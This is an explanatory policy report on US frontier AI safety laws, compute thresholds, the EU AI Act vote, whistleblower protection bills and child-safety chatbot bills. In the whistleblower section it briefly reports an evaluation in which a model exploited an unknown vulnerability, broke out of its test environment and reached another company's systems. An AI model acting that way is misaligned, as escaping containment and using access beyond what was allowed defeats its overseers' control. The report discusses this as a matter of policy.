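Utah was a harder test because Republicans control its legislature. Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had criticised the ten-year moratorium, sponsored HB 286 in 2026. The bill would have required large developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. The White House wrote to state Senate leaders in February to oppose it, and it did not pass. In Michigan, the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill in 2025 that included safety plans and yearly audits.

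Neither bill had become law by July 2026, when Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So Republicans have written and voted for this kind of legislation, but no Republican-controlled state has enacted it. The Utah case suggests that the president's opposition is a large part of the reason, though many state bills fail without White House opposition.

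### Objections to the laws

The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is weaker here than for AI laws in general, since the three laws' definitions match almost word for word. OpenAI calls the shared template "reverse federalism" and supports it as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market, with roughly 20% of the population. California and Illinois don't want Congress to stop them from regulating frontier models, but both stop their own cities and counties from doing so.

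Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the start-up lobby group, argued that the Illinois audits broke this uniformity. He had expected three states to follow one framework in the first year. The audits do set Illinois apart, but they don't require a company to do anything that contradicts its obligations in California. In May 2026, New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add outside verification in his state. It was in committee with no co-sponsors, according to Smith Moses (2026). California has also returned to the subject with the auditor bills that Newsom signed in 2026.

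Kudon also called audits an expensive requirement for start-ups, though few start-ups have the $500 million in revenue at which the audits would apply. His better argument is that more companies will pass that mark as the industry grows. He told senators that $500 million was "actually not that much money".

The California trade groups objected to the paperwork that everyone would have to do. They thought a $1 million fine for a technical error was excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that a company may not know all the facts 15 days after an incident. The laws address some of these objections. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, a developer can amend its report when it learns more, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not count as false. The new reports also need not add much work, since a developer can satisfy the rule with the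 system card it would normally publish with a model.

Their warning about security is more serious. Every three months, developers must tell the state about the catastrophic risks of models that they use only internally, and a foreign intelligence service would want to read those summaries. The laws require agencies to restrict access, but a state emergency office is not set up to protect such secrets. The danger is manageable because a summary can leave out the technical details an attacker would need, but it is still a reason not to ask for more detail than officials will use.

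Other critics object that the penalties are too small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that could have to pay it, and far less for the largest. Such a fine is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a model worth billions. Supporters can reply that a public lawsuit would damage a company's reputation more than its finances. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, while a common rule would keep them all at the same level. That works only if breaking the rule has consequences, so the small fines are a weakness.

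Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that its audits only check whether a company followed its own plan. A company could promise to do four things, do all four, pass the audit, and still release something dangerous. The statute also limits the audit to the section on plans and disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section.

TechNet had nearly the opposite complaint, that the audits would force private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards. Checking a company against its own promises is one way to reduce that problem, since the auditor doesn't have to decide how much safety is enough. There is no agreed standard yet, and Illinois would need one before it could require auditors to judge the danger itself.

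The Illinois audits could still be useful. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, must have experience with experts in frontier safety, and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If developers write vague plans to make the audits easy, outsiders will at least be able to read the plans and point out that they are vague. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill was a positive step but worried that such modest rules could become the long-term norm.

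### Incident reporting in Congress

No federal law requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act. Their bill would have had federal standards officials look at voluntary ways to track AI incidents. The full House never voted on it. The latest attempt, the AI Incident Reporting Act of July 2026, had not become law by early December.

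California and New York allow their agencies to recognise a federal incident reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own. Developers can then follow the federal standard instead, though they would still have to send New York a copy of each report. This gives companies most of the benefit of a single national system without Congress having to override any state law.

Illinois makes the exchange harder because it will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits comparable to its own. A federal law covering only incident reports, the easiest kind for the two parties to agree on, would therefore not replace the Illinois rules unless Congress also preempted them.

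## Why do AI safety laws use thresholds of computing power?

AI safety laws use computing power to decide which developers they cover because it is one of the few things a developer knows about a model before training it. Very large amounts of computing power are also so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and nearly all start-ups. Sponsors point to this exemption when answering the complaint that safety rules crush small companies, but it has won over fewer opponents than one might expect.

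American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), ten times the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25.

### How to estimate training computation

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. This gives a simple estimate:

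training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these "active" parameters count.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25, FLOP. That is above the European threshold and well below the American one. A model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds both. But if its developer stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, and the model would probably be almost as capable.

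A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would need almost four months to reach 10^26 operations. A company has to plan a training run that large and reserve the chips well in advance. The European rules rely on developers being able to anticipate how much computing power they will use. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the EU's threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

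Computing power is only a stand-in for danger. The case for using it is that AI has improved mostly through larger training runs, so the most capable models at any time are generally the ones that took the most computation to train.

### From Biden's order to the state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later AI safety laws have used the same threshold.

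| Rule | Training computation | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Above 10^26 | None | Revoked |
| SB 1047, California | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force in California, from January 2027 in the others |
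| Great American AI Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for any of the frontier duties | Draft |

Later laws use the developer's revenue as their financial test, where SB 1047 used the cost of training the model. The change matters because training keeps getting cheaper. A model that costs $150 million to train today might cost $80 million in a few years and fall below a cost threshold, but cheaper training would not reduce its developer's revenue.

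If a developer uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model but has less than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, the states require little more from it than incident reports and basic facts about its models, such as their intended uses.

This leaves a gap for companies that have raised billions from investors but sell very little. Such a company could train one of the world's most powerful models and have only the basic duties under state laws. It might have no duties under the Great American AI Act, because the draft's definition of a frontier developer requires more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

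### Do thresholds win over opponents?

SB 53 is the clearest case of a sponsor using thresholds as a concession. Wiener raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both changes among those meant to address opponents' concerns.

Yet the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, were still listed as opponents when the committee met that September, and three other business groups wanted further changes. The committee noted that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. These groups also largely represent established companies, which gain little from an exemption for small ones. But in Illinois, even a start-up lobby, the American Innovators Network, opposed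 audits that few start-ups would face.

SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the idea that thresholds remove opponents. Almost no start-up or university could have spent $100 million on training a model, the bill's threshold, yet the bill still failed. This is perhaps partly because small companies build on models that large ones release, so they have reason to object to a rule that doesn't apply to them directly. The later laws also required much less of the companies they covered, which probably reduced opposition more than the revenue test did.

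The computing threshold does more than the revenue test to keep universities from being covered by these laws. A large university with a hospital can take in far more than $500 million a year but would struggle to pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

European governments have behaved as the political theory predicts. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The European threshold is low enough to cover companies that an American-style threshold would exempt, and there is no revenue test to protect them.

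In the United States, the exemption probably helps most with undecided legislators. A pro-business Republican can vote for a law like Illinois's without imposing much on any company in the district. The exemption also weakens the pro-technology right's argument that safety rules protect big companies from competition, since the duties apply to the big companies. The 10^26 threshold itself doesn't seem to be partisan, since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, kept it in the draft he wrote with Lori Trahan even though Trump had revoked the order that introduced it. It is impossible to say how many votes the threshold has won, because no legislature has voted on it separately from the accompanying duties.

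### What the thresholds miss

The most common criticism of these thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2027, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

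Developers can also avoid the thresholds through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) studied models with up to 14 billion parameters and notes that, at these sizes, distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and costs much less. By the formula above, training a model with 14 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither threshold would apply. But small models that reason well are still far behind frontier models, and the result doesn't show that distillation can transfer a frontier model's most dangerous abilities.

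Developers can also take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it for a new purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Illinois counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That stops a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into smaller ones. It does less about a company that modifies a powerful open model using little computation, since California's definition of a frontier developer, at least, depends on how much computation the developer itself used or meant to use.

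The hardest problem for the thresholds is computation used after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that with these methods, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. The European and American thresholds count none of this extra computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running AI models used about four times as much computation as training them, and suggests that any measure of performance should include both.

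Other critics think that a model is the wrong thing to regulate, because some dangers come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models and how it uses them internally, and don't depend on the size of one training run. The state laws partly address this by adding a revenue test and requiring plans for internal use. Newsom objected to SB 1047 for a different reason. His veto message said the bill didn't take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

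The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have crossed 10^26. If that happens, the laws will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, and more companies will have a reason to oppose the laws.

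Critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the computing threshold, and technical progress strengthens both arguments. Those who worry about efficient but dangerous models would have to lower it to cover them, while those who worry about burdening ordinary companies want to raise it.

### Other ways to draw the line

A law could instead tie its threshold to the largest model at the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold set at a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model would capture about 15 models a year, with little growth over time. This would keep the law focused on the frontier, but models that are still dangerous could fall below the threshold as competitors train larger ones. Regulators would also need to know how much computation the largest model took, which companies don't always disclose or even track.

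Another option is to test what models can do. This is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a law that protects unreleased models from theft has to apply before the tests are finished. Many defenders of thresholds therefore see them as a first filter, to be followed by tests. Ansari agrees, calling thresholds "necessary" but "not sufficient".

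Regulators could also watch how people use models, for example by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers and keep records. Ansari examined twenty such measures and found that working commercial technology already exists for fifteen, though none was adequate against a capable government running the model itself. Monitoring users would intrude on their privacy far more than counting a company's chips. Libertarians and civil-rights advocates would probably object, so a technically better rule could easily have less support across political camps.

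The AI Act combines several of these approaches. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge, its developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It may consider test results, the size of the training data, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

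That flexibility addresses several of the criticisms, but it gives officials a lot of discretion, which American opponents of AI rules particularly dislike. California has moved away from giving officials this discretion. SB 1047 would have let a new state board update which models the law covered, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Under the final version of SB 53, the Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, starting in 2027, but any change requires legislation.

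### The European Parliament's vote

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the result for each political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 |
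| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Members outside any group | 20 | 7 | 9 |

Most voting members of every group except The Left were in favour, so support ran from the Greens to the far right. The firmest opposition came from the political left, which in America usually wants more regulation of technology companies.

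Supporters praised different things. The Greens/EFA group emphasised fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, while Renew was proud of setting "global norms". Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reported that Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland said his party supported regulating AI in principle but thought it best left to individual countries. Republican governors made a similar federalism argument a year later.

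The vote is weak evidence of what members thought about computing thresholds. The law was long and also banned social scoring and restricted the police's use of biometric identification, and many members may have had no opinion on whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require another vote in Parliament. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported a revision in 2025. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

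The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many rules but kept the duties for the largest models on schedule, as the National Law Review explains. Those duties became enforceable on 2 August with the threshold still at 10^25, and Ansari listed the same figure in September. The scientific panel discussed its first areas of work in November, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold.

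Enforcement may matter more than the exact threshold, because developers calculate their own training computation and officials have limited means of checking it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, including how much computation they use.

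## Why do whistleblower protections have sponsors in both parties but no federal law?

Officials who can't check a developer's figures depend on people inside the company to tell them when something is wrong. Federal law gives those people little protection. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to change this, but it is still in committee. It has probably stalled because the committee has other priorities and because its sponsors have been trying to pass it inside a larger bill. There is no public sign that either party opposes it.

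### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law is a collection of separate statutes. Those that cover private companies mostly protect people who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. An AI developer can endanger the public without committing any of these offenses.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have prevented OpenAI from firing them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.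 Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York's law is broader, so the lack of whistleblower protection in the state's final RAISE Act probably mattered less.

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raise concerns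 about risk, and to tolerate public warnings when other channels have failed.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman the same year about OpenAI's agreements. Grassley's interest in whistleblowers is much older than his interest in AI. He and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wrote the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron.

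### What the bill would do

Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill's official record also lists two other Republican sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democratic sponsors, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. One Republican and one Democrat sponsored a companion bill in the House.

The text of the Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three things:

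- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI as advanced as the best of its time

The person reporting would need only a reasonable belief that one of these had occurred. The last item partly fills a gap in the state laws, which don't require a company to report the theft of a model until somebody gets hurt. Under the bill, an employee could safely report weak security before a theft happened.

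The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company who have the authority to act, but not reports to journalists or the public.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If 180 days passed without a final decision, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. To win, the employee would have to show the report was a contributing factor in the company's decision, which is easier than showing it was the main reason. The remedies would be reinstatement with full seniority, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal fees.

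Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the dispute into private arbitration. Companies could still ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, but could not enforce them against protected reports. Someone in Kokotajlo's position might still have to choose between the equity and the freedom to criticise the company in public, and the open letter would have had no protection.

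### Why the sponsors can agree

People can support the bill while disagreeing about which AI dangers are real. An engineer who warns Congress that a chatbot is encouraging children to harm themselves would have the same protection as one who warns that a model can help design a biological weapon. Blackburn and Hawley have worked for years on dangers to children, while AI safety advocates care most about dangers like biological weapons.

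Support outside Congress is similarly mixed. Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised a letter from 22 groups backing the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the National Employment Law Project, the privacy-minded Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Decency Coalition. Most voters in both parties also support such protections.

Grassley presents the bill as an ordinary accountability measure. In a 2025 interview with A Starting Point, he described whistleblowers as "just patriotic Americans" and government as a referee within the free enterprise system. The bill also sets no safety standard and requires no new paperwork, which makes it easier for a pro-business Republican to support.

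### California's law and the House draft

California already has a narrower version in SB 53, which lost its protection for contractors before it passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law protects a warning only if the danger meets its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires harm on a huge scale in a single incident. The engineer worried about a chatbot and self-harm would probably not qualify, however many separate children were at risk. The federal bill would protect that engineer if the danger was substantial and specific.

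The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies the federal bill's procedures, remedies and ban on waivers almost word for word. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, leaving out the bill's separate categories for dangers and security lapses. It also protects disclosures of the kind covered by the statute for federal employees, which includes substantial and specific dangers. So a private employee who reported a danger that broke no law might be covered, but only if a court agreed that a rule written for civil servants applied to AI companies. It would be much safer to put the danger standard in the draft itself.

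The draft would also create federal safety duties for large developers, and employees could report breaches of those duties, so its narrower definition does less harm than it otherwise would. The duties expire after three years unless Congress renews them, but the whistleblower section has no expiry date, so the protection for reporting breaches could outlast many of the rules.

A related problem is that neither federal version's definition of an AI violation includes breaches of state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the Senate bill would not protect a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules unless the breach also fitted one of the bill's own categories. The same would be true in Illinois. This gap matters more the longer Congress leaves frontier safety to the states.

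### Trade secrets and loose definitions

Employers may worry that staff could disclose trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The bill would let an employee give details of an unreleased model to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and it has no rules on how the recipient must protect them. Grassley says he doesn't want to abolish non-disclosure agreements or companies' rights to confidentiality. The text mostly supports this. It covers only "lawful" acts and disclosures to a limited set of recipients, so a company could still enforce an agreement against someone who talked to a competitor. A secure channel at one agency would remove much of the remaining risk, though employees should still be able to go to Congress if they distrust the agency.

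Employers also have reason to object to how broadly the bill defines AI. The definition includes systems that learn from experience and any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so the bill could cover a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool or a bank that screens loan applications with AI. There is an exclusion for everyday products that contain AI, such as word processors, but it doesn't clearly apply to every part of the definition. This breadth could turn employers outside the tech industry against the bill. But the bill costs an employer very little unless it retaliates against someone, so small companies have less need for an exemption from this bill than from requirements for safety plans or audits.

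Courts have been interpreting the vague-sounding phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about federal employees for three decades, but "failure to appropriately respond" has no such history. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete the second phrase. They fear that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic measure. The burden may be lighter in practice, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes the response was inadequate. But a judge would have to decide what was reasonable without any precedent, and deleting the phrase would make the law clearer for both employers and employees.

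A company might also fear that an employee who expects to be fired will raise a safety concern just to gain protection. Either side's motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, if her objections counted as protected reports, she could have won by showing that they contributed to the decision, unless OpenAI proved that it would have fired her anyway.

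Some of the bill's supporters want to make it much stronger. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, prison terms for managers who retaliate, and protection for foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer. They also want the bill to cover unvested equity explicitly. They cite self-reported figures showing that median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay would equal about one year's total pay for each year lost.

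Their most useful proposal may be to cover outside evaluators, who test a developer's models and could lose access to them even though the developer doesn't employ them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so more people will soon be in this position. The fines and prison terms would be harder to add without losing the bill's pro-business supporters.

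### Why it has waited

On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed a different whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, at the request of John Thune, the Republican majority leader (transcript on congress.wiki, 2026). The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, sponsored by the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, would protect people who work for federal contractors from retaliation ordered by a government employee. Unanimous consent leaves no roll call, so this doesn't count as a cross-party floor vote, but one objection would have stopped the bill from passing that way.

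The House debated the contractor bill on 30 November. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that members of both parties spoke for it and that it won a voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the Wisconsin Republican managing the bill, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision to a recorded vote. The House was considering an amended version, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026), so the Senate would have to approve the changes.

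Given the contractor bill, senators probably don't object to whistleblower protection in general, but the bill is weaker evidence of how they would vote on AI. It extends protection that contractors already had to cover a particular kind of retaliation by government employees. Grassley's bill would create a new right against private employers, in an industry with a lot of money for lobbying. Some senators might accept the first bill and resist the second. They could do so privately, because a committee chairman who never schedules a vote doesn't have to explain why.

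The choice of committee is a better-supported explanation. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill concerns employment, so it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chairs that committee, so the 22 groups addressed their letter to him. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, still showed the May 2025 referral as the latest action. Hawley's bill on chatbots and children went to the Judiciary Committee, which approved it unanimously. Grassley could probably have got a committee vote on his whistleblower bill if it had gone there too, though Hawley's experience suggests that the full Senate might not have taken it up.

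A bill for people who report chip smuggling has fared better in committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a Commerce Department programme to reward people who report export violations. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* presents it as part of a package against the Chinese Communist Party. Smuggling is already illegal, so the bill avoids the difficult question of which dangers an employee may report when no law has been broken. It also came before a committee that was already working on chip controls.

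In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to get around the delay by proposing nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senators file many more such amendments than they adopt, and the defence bill's final text is not yet public. An amendment is a reasonable route for a bill with broad support and no floor time, but it may also have given Cassidy's committee less reason to act on the original bill.

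Attaching the protections to a broad AI law is riskier. The Great American AI Act draft combined them with three years of preemption, so a Democrat who wanted the whistleblower section would have had to accept the loss of state authority. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The three leading frontier bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws alone, but a whistleblower clause in one of them would pass only if Congress also agreed to give the government power over model releases.

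Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Bernie Sanders, the senior member of the labour committee on the Democratic side, is in line to chair it. He is unlikely to delay an AI bill for lack of interest, but some Republicans may be warier of one he promotes.

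## Have child protection rules for AI drawn wider support than rules on catastrophic risk?

Child protection rules have drawn wider support in Congress, at least when they required little of AI developers. The Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes, passed the House 409 to 2 in 2025 and is now law. No federal bill on catastrophic risk has got that far. But later bills on chatbots and children have stalled, partly because their supporters disagree about how much to require of companies. The gap is less clear in the states, since the Illinois House passed a frontier safety law 110 to 0.

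### The Take It Down Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without their consent, including deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor, the Biblical Recorder reports. The act also protects adults, but teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them were prominent in the campaign for it.

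The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it on 28 April. NewsNation's *Bill criminalizing deepfake revenge porn passes House, heads to Trump's desk* lists the only two members who voted no, the Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison. Trump had already told Congress he looked forward to signing the bill, and he signed it on 19 May. Republicans therefore didn't have to choose between supporting the bill and supporting the president, as some had to over chip exports.

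The act is modest as AI regulation. It punishes people who post images and imposes duties on the websites that host them, but it requires nothing of the developers whose models generate the images.

### Chatbot bills in Congress

Bills on chatbots put duties on AI companies themselves. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, for anyone under 18. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026, after what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

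The House passed a broader bill, the KIDS Act, in June. It would require online platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and require parental controls for chatbots. The bill had left committee in March on a party-line vote. Brett Guthrie, its Republican sponsor, then reached a compromise with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, that added privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. Pallone called the new version "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

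Even so, Democrats voted for the bill by only 104 to 85, while Republicans backed it 162 to 32, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF JUNE 29, 2026* (2026). The result meets the definition of a cross-party floor vote, but only 55% of voting Democrats supported the bill, and it cleared the two-thirds requirement by 11 votes.

Many critics thought the House bill was too weak. Senators Marsha Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell wanted the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act instead, which would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders. The Senate had passed a similar bill 91–3 in 2024. In August 2026 the Commerce Committee unanimously approved the new one, in a package that would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" so parents can manage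 a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The dispute is therefore mostly between the two chambers, with a Republican and a Democrat leading each side.

| Measure | Latest vote | Party split | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | House, 409–2 | Both noes Republican | Law |
| KIDS Act | House, 267–117 | Republicans 162–32, Democrats 104–85 | Not law |
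| Kids Online Safety Act | Senate Commerce Committee, unanimous | No member opposed it | Not law |
| GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0 | No member opposed it | Not law |

The annual defence bill may be the quickest way to pass online safety legislation. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, got a bill into the Senate's package of amendments. Their bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) also reports that the Senate passed a bill in January letting people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, but that the House had not taken it up.

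### State laws and attorneys general

States controlled by each party have passed their own rules. Republican-controlled Texas enacted a law in June 2025 that bans AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to encourage self-harm, as well as systems that pose as a child in sexually explicit conversations. In Democratic-controlled California, SB 243, signed that October, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue over violations. Both laws took effect in January 2026. California's probably does more to change how companies behave, because the Texas ban on encouraging self-harm depends on intent, which is hard to prove.

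Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms, and Newsom feared this would amount to a total ban. Legislators elsewhere had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

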